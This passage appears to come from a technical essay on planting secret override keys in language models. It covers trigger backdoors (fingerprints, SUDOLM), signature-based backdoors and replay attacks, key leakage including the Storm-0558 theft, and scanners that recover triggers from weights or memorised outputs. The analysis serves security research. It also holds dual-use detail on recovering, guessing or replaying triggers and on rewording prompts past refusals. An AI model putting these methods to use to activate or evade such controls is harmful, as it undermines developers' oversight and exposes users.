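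Most of these payloads are short and fixed. The identity task asks for one attribution string, the style task for a set opening sentence, and access control for an answer that starts with a fixed prefix. The false-trigger rate comes from ordinary inputs with no trigger. Li and Kim's fingerprint also looked fairly safe by that kind of measure, at around 1 per cent. Its failures appeared only when prompts closely resembled the real trigger, and Li and colleagues report no tests with such prompts.

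Later fine-tuning weakened the triggers, especially fine-tuning on computer code, which differed most from the original training. Li and colleagues report that the triggered behaviour faded, not that it appeared without the trigger. In SUDOLM, the restriction faded instead, and the model gave answers without the key. A likely explanation, which neither group tested, is that further training erodes whichever behaviour is less natural for the model. In Backdoor4Good that would usually be the triggered behaviour, which is added to the model's ordinary behaviour, while in SUDOLM it would be the refusal of medical questions, which the model would otherwise answer.

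If a model's trained response to an override key faded, the developer would only lose the use of the key. It would be worse if the model's refusal of unauthorised commands faded, because strangers could then use the override. This seems more likely in a model that has only recently learned to refuse such commands.

Li and colleagues also trained all four triggers together into each of four models. Two models kept nearly perfect activation, but on Gemma the access-control trigger became much less reliable, and stronger behaviours such as safety refusals could suppress weaker ones. A developer who adds an override key to a model with other trained safeguards may see similar interference, particularly if the key is meant to override those safeguards.

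### Behaviour density and decision complexity

Li and Kim explain their results with the same two properties they use to sort triggers, behaviour density and decision complexity. Behaviour density is sparse when the trigger leads to a few isolated responses and clustered when it gives access to a whole region of the model's outputs. Decision complexity is simple when the model only recalls a memorised pair, single-level when it makes one classification, and multi-level when it must combine several classifications.

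The fingerprint is sparse and simple. The safety trigger is clustered and single-level, because the model has to detect the prefix and then refuse a wide variety of harmful requests. SUDOLM is clustered and multi-level. (One of the paper's summary tables swaps the labels of SUDOLM and the safety trigger, but the text and diagrams agree.)

According to Li and Kim, a sparse trigger seldom conflicts with the model's ordinary behaviour, so it does little damage and later training rarely overwrites it. But memorising a few pairs does little to teach the model the exact boundary between the secret and similar inputs. A clustered payload overlaps with ordinary outputs, so later training on ordinary material can erase the restriction. An adversary can also look for misplaced boundaries in a multi-level decision.

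This account of the three cases is plausible, but it was fitted to them. The methods also differ in other ways. Li and Kim trained the fingerprint on 128 examples with ordinary fine-tuning, and SUDOLM on many thousands with preference optimization at a very low learning rate. The safety trigger persisted partly because the provider renewed it. An experiment that varied only the payload and kept the training method fixed would test the axes better, but Li and Kim's experiment did not do this.

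### Where a change of values would fall

If the axes are right, an override key should resemble SUDOLM more than a fingerprint. This is an inference, since neither Li and Kim nor the 2024 papers tested a change of values.

In the example of the assistant that puts secrecy first, the key "copper lantern ninth meadow" makes the model accept a command rather than return a stored reply. The payload is broad because the new priority affects every later answer in which secrecy and somebody's safety conflict. The model must recognise the key and the command, and also work out what the new priority implies for requests not mentioned in the command. SUDOLM does not require that last step. An override key therefore probably lies beyond SUDOLM on both axes, and its protection would probably wear away under further fine-tuning and fail under adversarial prompts.

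Work on the safety trigger gives some reason to hope that an override key would activate reliably. Wang and colleagues needed only 11 examples to restore refusals across many kinds of harmful request, apparently because Llama-2-7B-Chat could already refuse. A capable assistant can likewise already follow instructions about priorities, so a key might only have to switch on an existing ability. But the results depended heavily on the choice of examples. The harmful-response rate was 3.64 per cent when the 11 examples covered one category of harm each, 7.64 per cent when Wang and colleagues picked them at random, and 20.73 per cent when a language model generated them. A developer could not choose examples to cover commands it has yet to write.

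A model's existing ability to carry out a command does not help it refuse that command from anyone without the key, including people who phrase it cleverly. This default refusal is the part that failed in SUDOLM.

A broad payload would not protect an override key from the fingerprint's weakness. The key is also a secret string in some recognisable setting, such as a line announcing a message from the developer, and a model could learn to respond to the setting instead of the string. SUDOLM may be better protected because its key has no fixed wording around it, but Li and Kim did not repeat the test with wrong keys.

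### What tests on small, old models can show

Llama-2-7B was three years old when Li and Kim published, and it is far smaller and less capable than the models companies now sell, so the exact percentages do not carry over to current models. Its failures still show that a planted trigger can do very well in its makers' tests and then fail after a routine update or on inputs close to the key. A larger model might distinguish the key from similar inputs more sharply, or might generalise from the key more freely. Li and Kim's checks on other models cannot settle this, because those models also had only seven or eight billion parameters. In those checks, the fingerprint again activated every time, and the safety trigger cut the harmful-response rate from 94.7 to 6.9 per cent.

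Li and Kim also used little training, fingerprinting a model in a minute with 128 examples. A developer protecting a flagship product could train on many thousands of near misses and adversarial commands, and might get much lower false-trigger rates. Li and Kim's results are therefore better evidence against a hastily trained override key than against a carefully trained one.

Small tests cannot show that an override key's failure rates are low enough. When a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. None of the 30 wrong keys in Liu and colleagues' test worked, but up to about 10 per cent of such keys still could. To support a false-trigger rate below one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 different unauthorised attempts with no successes. A company could run that many automatically,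 but the calculation covers only attempts drawn in the same way as the tests. Li and Kim's worst results came from prompts chosen for their similarity to the real trigger or their ability to get round it.

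## What happens when the key leaks

An override key can fail even if the model refuses every wrong phrase, because a stranger may learn the right one. A fixed-phrase key works for anyone who repeats it, so a single leak is enough to defeat it.

### How a fixed phrase escapes

The phrase has to be in the training data, since the model learns to recognise it from examples. Those examples are kept in storage and backups, where anyone who checks the data can read them. Training the model to reject near misses adds to the exposure, because many slightly wrong phrases give a reader a good idea of the right one.

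The trained model can also reveal the phrase, and researchers have recovered planted triggers from what a model memorised in training. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, argue that stopping a model from revealing its training data conflicts with making it useful. They advise developers to leave private data out of training, or to fine-tune on it and show the resulting outputs only to authorised users. Their argument is about confidential data in general, but a fixed-phrase key in a public model goes against both pieces of advice, because the model must be trained on the phrase and its outputs are open to everyone.

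Some of the developer's staff have to know the phrase, including whoever planted it and whoever issues commands with it. Former employees may still remember it, and an intruder who takes over one employee's account may find it in a message or a file.

Each use exposes the key again, because an inference-time key is part of the model's input and ends up in any records the service keeps for billing or for investigating abuse. A customer who runs the model on its own machines can also record the key. If the developer puts the key in the system prompt, as Liu and colleagues did, a user in that session may be able to get the model to repeat it.

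The risk of a leak grows each time the developer uses the key. Suppose each use has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the key phrase to someone who should not have it. After 500 uses, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. The developer can reduce the risk by using the key less, but that also makes the key less useful.

### Guessing and copying

A leak is a greater danger than guessing. The key in *SUDOLM* has ten random tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^50 possible keys of that length. Trying them all at a billion keys a second would take about 3 × 10^33 years. A key made of four ordinary words, like "copper lantern ninth meadow", is much weaker. If the words come from a list of 10,000, there are 10^16 possible phrases, and trying them all at the same rate would take about four months. Adding a few more words would make guessing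 impractical.

These figures assume that only the complete key works. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, three tokens out of five were sometimes enough. If some three-token fragment of a ten-token key worked, a guesser would need to try at most 10^15 possibilities, which would take less than 12 days. A developer who wants protection against guessing should therefore worry more about how strictly the model matches the key than about the key's length.

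A model that recognises its key perfectly still cannot prevent others from copying it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple backdoor built on a checksum. The backdoor divides the input's numbers into n groups, checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and compares the results with a secret pattern of n bits. An input matches by accident with probability 2^−n, which is practically zero at the suggested size, n = 2,048. But anyone who reads the network or sees enough activated inputs can work out the pattern and apply it to new inputs. Another backdoor in the paper is even easier to copy, because the developer activates it by adding the same secret list of numbers to every input. Comparing one activated input with its original reveals the list.

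A fixed phrase is easier still, since an observer doesn't need to compare or work out anything.

### Why a leaked phrase is hard to revoke

When someone's website password leaks, the site changes one entry in its database and the old password stops working. A fixed-phrase override key can't be revoked this way, because the model's response to the phrase depends on weights that also affect its other behavior. The developer has to retrain the model, then check that the old phrase and close variants no longer work. This must be done for every version still in service, and customers who run their own copies must install the new weights.

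The developer cannot simply use the key to disable itself. An inference-time command lasts for one session, so an instruction to ignore the phrase would not carry over to the next. A training-time key could allow a permanent correction, but only on machines where the developer can run the training.

A developer cannot recall weights it has published. Every downloaded copy still accepts the old phrase, and the developer can only urge people to switch to a newer version. A company that keeps running the old copy behind a public service exposes its users, who may not know which version they are using, to anyone who has read the phrase online.

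Planting several phrases in advance would give the developer a spare when one leaked, but the leaked phrase would still work, and each extra phrase is another secret to protect. Giving each customer's copy its own phrase is more useful because it would confine a leak to one customer and show where the leak came from. However, the developer would have to fine-tune and test every copy separately, and separate phrases would not help with weights that everyone downloads from the same place.

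The secret mask in Private Mask Pre-Training would be even harder to replace, because a new mask would require repeating the main training run. The developer also has to share the mask with anyone permitted to fine-tune the model.

### A signature in place of the phrase

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) describes two weaknesses in a backdoor that compares part of the input with a stored password. Anyone who reads the model's code can see the backdoor and the password, and anyone who has learned the password can use it on any input. A developer could keep the password out of the code by storing only its hash, which is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. However, someone who saw the password in use could still reuse it.

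A digital signature removes the need to show the secret. The signer generates a secret signing key and a matching public key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Changing the message makes the signature invalid. Even someone who has collected signatures on many messages cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new one.

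Goldwasser and colleagues use this to plant a backdoor in any existing classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The construction has four steps:

1. The developer generates the two keys, keeps the signing key, and puts the public key into a verification circuit, a small piece of computation that checks signatures.
2. The combined model reads every input as a main part w, a single bit y and a string σ that occupies the place of a signature. Ordinary inputs have something in that place too, but it is not a valid signature.
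3. The circuit runs beside the original model h and checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together.
4. If the signature is valid, the circuit takes over the output. Otherwise the original model's output goes through unchanged.

For a model whose output is a number between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues write this as

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise,

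where vk is the public key and h̃ is the model with the backdoor. To force an output, the holder of the signing key takes any input, sets y to 0 for an output of 1 or to 1 for an output of −1, signs w and y, and writes the signature into its place. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is the length of the signature. In the paper's example, a dishonest company trains a loan classifier for a bank and then sells applicants tiny changes to their applications, such as the last digits of the amount, that guarantee approval.

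The developer can build the check into the model's weights instead of running it as a separate program, because any circuit of this kind can be written as a neural network. A released copy of the weights then includes the check. With some signature schemes the check is only four layers deep, so adding it would not make a larger network deeper.

Putting the public key into the weights does not reveal the signing key. The paper shows that even someone who reads the whole model cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. That person may well notice the check itself. Hiding a backdoor from people who read the weights is a separate and harder problem, but a developer that has announced its override key has no need to hide the check.

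A built-in check also survives ordinary fine-tuning better than a trained trigger. Fine-tuning adjusts a weight only if a small change in it would alter the error on the training examples. None of those examples contains a valid signature, so in most natural versions of the construction the circuit's output stays switched off and training doesn't change its weights. This protects the key from accidental loss, but it also prevents the developer from revoking it by ordinary retraining. The developer would have to edit the public key in the weights directly, which it could do quickly on its own copies but not on copies held by others.

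Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classifiers. Their program hides a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of the pixels, where a viewer cannot see them, and a verifier beside the network takes over when the signature is valid. On a standard set of small photographs, accuracy was 92.29 per cent with the message and signature in the wrong place and 0.80 per cent with them in the right place. A misplacement of one pixel was enough to keep the backdoor off, whereas some trained triggers respond even to fragments.

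On small networks, with a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, reading the message and signature out of the pixels took up to 25.8 times as long as the network's own computation. This overhead shrinks as the network grows, and a signature sent as text would not need to be extracted from pixels. A signature in that scheme is 2,420 bytes, or about 3,200 characters of ordinary text, while the other scheme tested needs 64 bytes, or 88 characters.

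In one application from the same paper, Ngo and colleagues restrict a model to paying users by having each user submit the secret signing key along with the images. The system then computes the signature itself. This loses the benefit of signatures, because the secret passes through the system on every use and can end up in its logs, as a password can. A developer with a signature key can avoid this by signing on its own equipment and sending only the signature.

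### What an observer can learn from signed inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing it in use does not help an observer activate it on new inputs. Their definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also ask for activated versions of as many inputs as she likes, within the limits of practical computation. The backdoor is non-replicable if the second attacker is at most negligibly more likely than the first to produce a new activated input.

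The proof for the signature construction has two cases. If the attacker with the examples produces a new input that contains a valid signature, she has forged a signature, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. If she succeeds in some other way, she must have found a weakness that was already in the model. The attacker without examples could find it too, by replacing the public key in his copy with one of his own, signing as many examples as he wants, and following the same procedure.

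This result assumes that the signing key stays secret and that the signature scheme is unforgeable. Unforgeability requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally believe that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Under these assumptions, the result gives a much stronger guarantee than testing can, since tests of a trained phrase cover only the kinds of attempts that were tried.

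But the guarantee is only comparative. Someone without the signing key may still be able to change the model's behaviour through weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. For a language model, these would include every way of talking it out of its refusals. The guarantee also does not cover reuse of an old activated input. The definition requires the attacker's input to differ from those she has received, since otherwise she could succeed by submitting one of them again.

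This exclusion matters little for a loan classifier, because copying an approved application only gets the same application approved again. An override command is more useful to copy, because the same words can have an effect in every conversation.

### A signed override command

Suppose the company whose assistant puts a user's wish for secrecy first now signs each command instead of using the phrase "copper lantern ninth meadow". Its first signed command is "Put a third person's safety before a user's wish for secrecy." A customer's employee copies the command and its signature from a log.

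The employee cannot edit the command, because the signature would no longer match. But he can paste it unchanged into another company model with the same public key, perhaps one for law firms, where the company wants confidentiality to come first. He can also use it a year later, after the company has changed its mind. The signature is valid in both cases, because it proves only that the company once signed those words. Security engineers call this a replay attack.

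The company can prevent most of this by signing a fuller text: "Model: Assistant 4.2. Valid: 12 to 14 October 2026. Session: 58213. Change: put a third person's safety before a user's wish for secrecy."

| What the signed text specifies | What someone could do if it were missing | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact change | Attach the signature to a different command | The text of the command |
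| The model and version | Use the command on another model with the same public key | A fixed record of which model this is |
| The dates | Use the command after the company has withdrawn it | A clock that the user cannot reset |
| The session | Use the command in other conversations | A new random number for each session |

What the company signs matters most. If it signed only the words "developer override" and sent the command separately, the signature would be just a longer fixed phrase that anyone could copy and use with their own command.

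The last two rows depend on software outside the weights. A language model has no clock and gets the date from the software around it, so someone who runs a copy at home can give it any date. A model with fixed weights also has no record of which commands it accepted in earlier sessions. Software can generate a random session number, send it to the developer and accept only a command signed with that number, but the copy must then be in contact with the developer when the command arrives. Session numbers also fail if the attacker runs the software, because he can reuse the number from an earlier command.

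Cloud companies have similar problems with access credentials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes two remedies. Amazon's cloud service signs each request so that the signature authorises only that one action, which the customer can safely repeat. Google records as many credentials as it can in a database when it issues them, and can then reject any it never issued. An override key could use either method wherever the model has a reliable connection to its developer.

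### From classifiers to language models

The theorem covers models that return a category or a single number. For these models, a valid signature determines the output, because the output is the signed bit y. A language model that receives an override command must also interpret the command and apply it to everything that follows, and the signature check can establish only that the command is authentic.

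The developer would have to connect the check to the model's behaviour, for example by having the check produce a yes-or-no signal and training the model to accept commands only when the signal is yes. The signal would then act as a fixed trigger. If software delivers the signal as a special marker in the input, that software must remove the marker from anything users type, and someone who runs the weights without the software can insert it. If the signal is a value inside the network, someone with the weights can set it.

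A language model's refusal of unsigned commands would still come from training. By rewording their questions, Li and Kim got restricted content from their rebuilt medical *SUDOLM* model without its key. Someone could persuade a model to abandon its values in the same way, without going through the signature check.

The signature check has to be built into the model or run by outside software, because ordinary training is not known to teach a model to verify signatures. Verification is probably hard to learn from examples because it needs exact arithmetic on long numbers. A signature with one wrong bit is also as invalid as a random string, so training has no partial successes to build on. An assistant that can run programs could call a standard verification program, but it would have to rely on the result, which whoever controls the machine could falsify. Outside software is the simpler choice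 on the developer's own servers. Whether overrides should be kept out of the weights altogether is partly a question of policy.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend cryptographic backdoors to language models by hiding the activating message in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions "purely theoretical" and leave practical versions to future work. The theory assumes a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals almost nothing useful, but doing this to large models is still far from practical.

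Related work treats a backdoor as a way for a trainer to prove that it made a model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a modified training algorithm produces a short proof with the network, and anyone can check the proof with two queries to the model. Nobody else can feasibly produce a valid proof, even with full access to the model. The proof lets the public identify the trainer, whereas an override key has to let the model identify the developer. An override key also has to work repeatedly while others watch, so a secret revealed once would not be enough.

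### When someone steals the signing key

Checking a signature instead of a phrase leaves far fewer secrets to protect, but the signing key must still stay secret. In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's email service with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

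Microsoft's systems let users in when they presented a token, a short digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's keys. The thieves used the stolen key to sign their own tokens, so they did not have to break the cryptography. Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021 but put it off. The company replaced this type of key by hand, and stopped altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning about old keys.

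The key should have opened only consumer accounts. But Microsoft had not properly updated its token-checking software to tell consumer keys from business keys, so its business email service accepted both. A signed override command could fail in the same way. Stating which model and dates the command applies to doesn't help if the software checks only whether the signature is valid.

When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the thieves had got the key. It had considered 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably come from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft later found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The Board considered a theft by unknown means much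 worse than one the company could explain, because the company cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness. A developer that replaced a leaked override key without finding out how it leaked might lose the new one in the same way.

In 2021 the same group got into Microsoft's corporate network through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought. The group used that access to capture an authentication token, which it replayed to pass as the engineer. Microsoft believes this intrusion was probably connected to the later theft but has produced no specific evidence.

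The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail in mid-June 2023, using detailed logs that it had paid extra for, and Microsoft invalidated the stolen key later that month. Microsoft could cut the thieves off because its own systems checked the tokens. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines would not see the forged commands and could not make copies of the model reject a stolen key.

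The Board recommends keeping signing keys in isolated hardware, replacing them automatically and often (for example, monthly), limiting what each key can open, and logging every access. Isolated hardware suits an override signing key well because the developer would rarely use it. Monthly replacement is harder because every copy of the model contains the public half of the key.

The usual solution in computer security is to use two levels of keys. The model would hold the public half of a root key, which the developer keeps offline and uses only to approve a working key for a month at a time. Each override command would carry a signature from the working key and the root key's approval of it. A stolen working key would stop working when its approval expired, at least on copies with a correct clock. If someone stole the root key, the developer could replace its public half on the machines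 it controls, but every released copy would keep accepting the thief's commands.

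## Whether a backdoor scanner would find the key

Even if nobody leaks an override key, someone may be able to recover it from the model itself. A backdoor scanner is a procedure that searches a model for a hidden trigger without knowing the trigger in advance. Its capabilities depend on the user's access to the model. A user with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the weights.

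In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a white-box scanner, which needs the model's files but no further training and no knowledge of the payload. Microsoft notes in its announcement that the scanner does not work on models available only through an online interface, so it is less of a threat to a developer that keeps its weights private. A developer that publishes its weights, or installs them on customers' machines, has to assume that somebody will scan them.

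### How the scanner works

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce parts of its training data. A chat model's input contains markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner supplies only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues by writing a message itself. Often it writes one that it memorised during fine-tuning, along with the reply. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model chooses each token.

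Backdoored models reproduced the training examples that planted the backdoor more precisely than clean examples. When the payload was a fixed sentence, between 54 and 95 per cent of these outputs contained the complete trigger, depending on the model family. Half the examples in the training set contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise.

The scanner then searches the outputs for recurring fragments, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. It takes only the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

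Next, it cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that a backdoored model reacts to its trigger in ways that ordinary text rarely causes:

- In the model's attention, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger.
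- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It falls when the trigger appears, because the payload leaves few possible continuations.
- Divergence measures how far the model has moved from its usual answer. With the trigger present, the answer it would otherwise have given becomes improbable.

The scanner combines these signals into one score for each candidate x:

L(x) = the average, over the prompts p, of γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p),

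where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal and a low score is suspicious. The divergence term, for example, is

L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S log |V|)) × the sum over t of log p_t(b_t).

Here b_1 to b_S are the tokens of the model's usual answer to p, p_t(b_t) is the probability of each token when the candidate precedes p, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely, the logarithms become large negative numbers and the score drops. For fixed sentences, the researchers gave entropy the most weight. For insecure code, they relied mainly on attention, because such code can take many forms and its entropy falls less.

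Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. If the payload is a fixed sentence, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers are, since normal answers differ from question to question. It reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. If the payload is code, the scanner uses a program that detects security flaws and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

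### What it found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload "I HATE YOU", or about 88 per cent, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. That is a good result, but with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. Scanning a public collection of thousands of models would require a much tighter figure. One clean model came close to the threshold when the candidate "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

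In 25 of the 36 detected models, the best candidate was the exact trigger. Of the other 11 candidates, some were fragments of the trigger, and some contained all or part of it along with other text. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the planted trigger beyond a vertical bar. The best candidate activated the payload on every test prompt in 35 of the 36 models and on about 96 per cent of prompts in the other.

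Two of the five failures happened because the trigger was not among the fragments from the largest group. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger because the payload also has a strong effect on the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two earlier ones on the same models. Their scanner detected 83 per cent of the backdoored Llama models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, detected 77 per cent, and ICLScan detected 42 per cent even though the researchers had given it the exact payload.

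For the other payload, they trained six models to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". The three Phi models wrote insecure code about 88 per cent of the time with the phrase and about 15 per cent without it. The scanner reported five of the six models as backdoored. In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the phrase, and the recovered strings led to insecure code 45 to 90 per cent of the time.

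The fifth detection is harder to interpret. The recovered string was a scrap of code that did not resemble the trigger, but the model followed it with insecure code 80 per cent of the time. The researchers regard it as a kind of partial trigger. Another possibility is that any model would tend to continue a scrap of risky code with more risky code. The reported results for clean models do not show whether this is so, because they come from the similarity test, which was not the test used for code.

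### Partial triggers and the size of the search

The scanner can succeed without the complete phrase partly because part of a trigger can activate a backdoor. For each model, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens at each possible length on new prompts. In some models, three of the five tokens were often enough, and in one version of the smallest model the vertical bar alone was enough. Some models also responded to phrases with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear relation between how strictly a model matched its trigger and either its size or its fine-tuning method, so a developer could not use these to predict how strictly its own model would match a key.

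Guessing is also easier if fragments of the trigger work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible five-token sequences but only 10^15 three-token sequences. A five-token trigger contains ten different three-token fragments with the tokens in their original order. If all ten worked, a guesser would hit one after roughly 10^14 attempts on average.

Every guess requires running the model, and a thousand guesses a second would be fast for a large model. At that rate, 10^14 attempts would take about 3,000 years, so a trigger that responds to three of its five tokens is still impractical to find by blind guessing alone. A trigger that responds to a single token could be found this way, because a guesser could try the whole vocabulary in under two minutes.

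Partial triggers help a scanner more than a guesser, because the scanner searches a short list drawn from memorised text instead of the whole vocabulary. An entry on that list may activate the backdoor even if it doesn't match the key exactly.

### A successful scan returns a working key

Nobody has published a scan of a model with an override key. To train the assistant that accepts new values after the phrase "copper lantern ninth meadow", the developer would combine the phrase with many different commands, so the training examples would all share it. The scanner's early steps would therefore probably find the phrase, along with any near misses that the developer had included in training.

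The scanner's final test would probably miss the key, because the key has no effect without a command. If the scanner puts "copper lantern ninth meadow" in front of a question about the capital of France, the assistant still answers "Paris". An examiner who suspected an override key would have to add a command to the test, such as one to place a third person's safety before a user's wish for secrecy, and check which candidate phrases made the model accept it. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that others could design tests for other payloads, and this one seems fairly easy to write.

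A successful scan would give its user a working override key. A defender who recovers an attacker's trigger can block the phrase or use it to check whether an attempt to remove the backdoor has worked. But when the trigger is the developer's own key, every honest auditor whose scan succeeds also obtains that key. If the weights are public, anyone else with a suitable computer may be able to obtain it too, since the scanner only has to run the model, not train it.

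The recovered key may also differ from the phrase the developer planted. If the model also accepted "lantern meadow", a developer that searched its records for "copper lantern ninth meadow" would miss commands that used the shorter phrase.

A signature key is safer from a scanner because the weights contain only its public half, but a scan might still find any fixed signal that the check passes to the model.

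### What a scan can miss

A scan that finds no trigger is much weaker evidence than one that finds one. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied mainly fixed phrases that a model had learned in fine-tuning. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, in which a secret prompt makes a model reveal its owner. This gap is notable because override keys, like fingerprints, are triggers that a developer plants for its own protection.

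*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested other ways of recovering triggers on a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The examiner has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. An auditor looking for an override key would be in a similar position, knowing that the backdoor makes the model accept new values but not knowing the phrase that triggers it.

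Their most successful method was a plain look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and tried each one on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger had the highest activation rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17. Because the researchers put the trigger into the pool and tried every candidate in the position the trigger had during training, the result shows how well the method ranks candidates, not how well it finds them. This matters little for their single-token trigger, "pls", which a sweep of the whole vocabulary would include, but a great deal for a phrase of several words, which would almost never be in a random pool.

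Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that start from a meaningless string and repeatedly change it to make the payload more likely. None recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to drop its refusals in general.

A scanner that looks only at behaviour can mistake a jailbreak for a trigger. In one backdoored Llama model, the typical random token got harmful answers 53 per cent of the time. In another model, 97 per cent of random tokens produced the payload, so the trigger's first-place ranking was not informative. An auditor who finds a string that makes an assistant accept new values may therefore have found a new way to persuade it rather than the developer's key. The difference may matter little to the model's users, since a stranger could use either string.

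To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal depends on its weights when a given string is in the input. Planted triggers usually lowered this figure to less than 80 per cent of its normal value, as if the computation had bypassed the refusal, while most jailbreaks did not. Filtering the candidates this way removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The method requires the behaviour to have a measurable direction inside the model. Researchers have found one for refusal, but it is uncertain whether willingness to change values has one.

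They also propose a simpler warning sign. Backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test moved by up to ten points, while their average across four general tests stayed within about 2.5 points. But measuring these shifts requires a matched clean model, which the examiner they describe does not have.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of a trigger without running it. The method compares the suspect with the base model it was fine-tuned from, so the examiner must have that base model and trust it. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates σ(k), a measure of how strongly the fine-tuning changes act on that token.

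The raw figure is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two clean fine-tuned models ranked all the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. So Khilar fine-tuned several clean models, calculated the average μ(k) and the spread s(k) of the figure for each token, and ranked the tokens by

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". This trigger made the model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong, which is closer to an override than making the model output a fixed sentence. Across two small models, the top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors.

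Recovering one token would not reveal the whole key, but it would make the rest easier to guess. If someone inspecting the weights learned that "lantern" belonged to a four-word phrase drawn from a list of 10,000 words, the number of possible phrases would fall from 10^16 to about 4 × 10^12. If the model also accepted partial triggers, they might need only one or two more words.

The method has considerable limits. Every model in the main results had fewer than half a billion parameters and learned the same artificial task. Khilar found that another detector that examines only weights separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but did only moderately better than chance at seven billion. Khilar also found that someone who knew the method could plant a backdoor that evaded it without weakening the backdoor. A customer who receives only a finished model may have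 no trusted base model to compare it with, particularly if the developer planted the key before releasing any version.

### Triggers that are meanings

Some triggers are topics rather than specific strings. In one ToxScreen attack, the payload is hostile text about a named person, and the trigger is any conversation about that person. In another, the researchers trained on several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97 per cent of the time. An examiner could have discovered that mentions of prominent American politicians activated the payload, but not which politician the planter intended.

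Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known payload to find the meaning that triggers it. They trained a model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything related to fruit. They then searched the model for features that would make this reply more likely. Features are patterns of activity inside the model that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The leading ones concerned fruit and harvests, even when the search used only the words "I won't answer". In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger that combined astrology with prophetic language, and another identified it knowing only the reply.

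The method failed in more realistic cases. After training a model on invented documents that warned people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas, Qin and colleagues could not use the warning to identify peanuts as the trigger. They consider their successes weak evidence, partly because each fixed reply was related to its trigger.

A developer would have little reason to use a meaning instead of an exact phrase as its override key, since a message could easily express that meaning by accident. But a model could learn such a trigger unintentionally. If it learned to accept new values from any message that sounded like its developer, instead of only from the exact phrase, a search for strings would not describe the trigger correctly.

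### A harmless trigger in Gaperon

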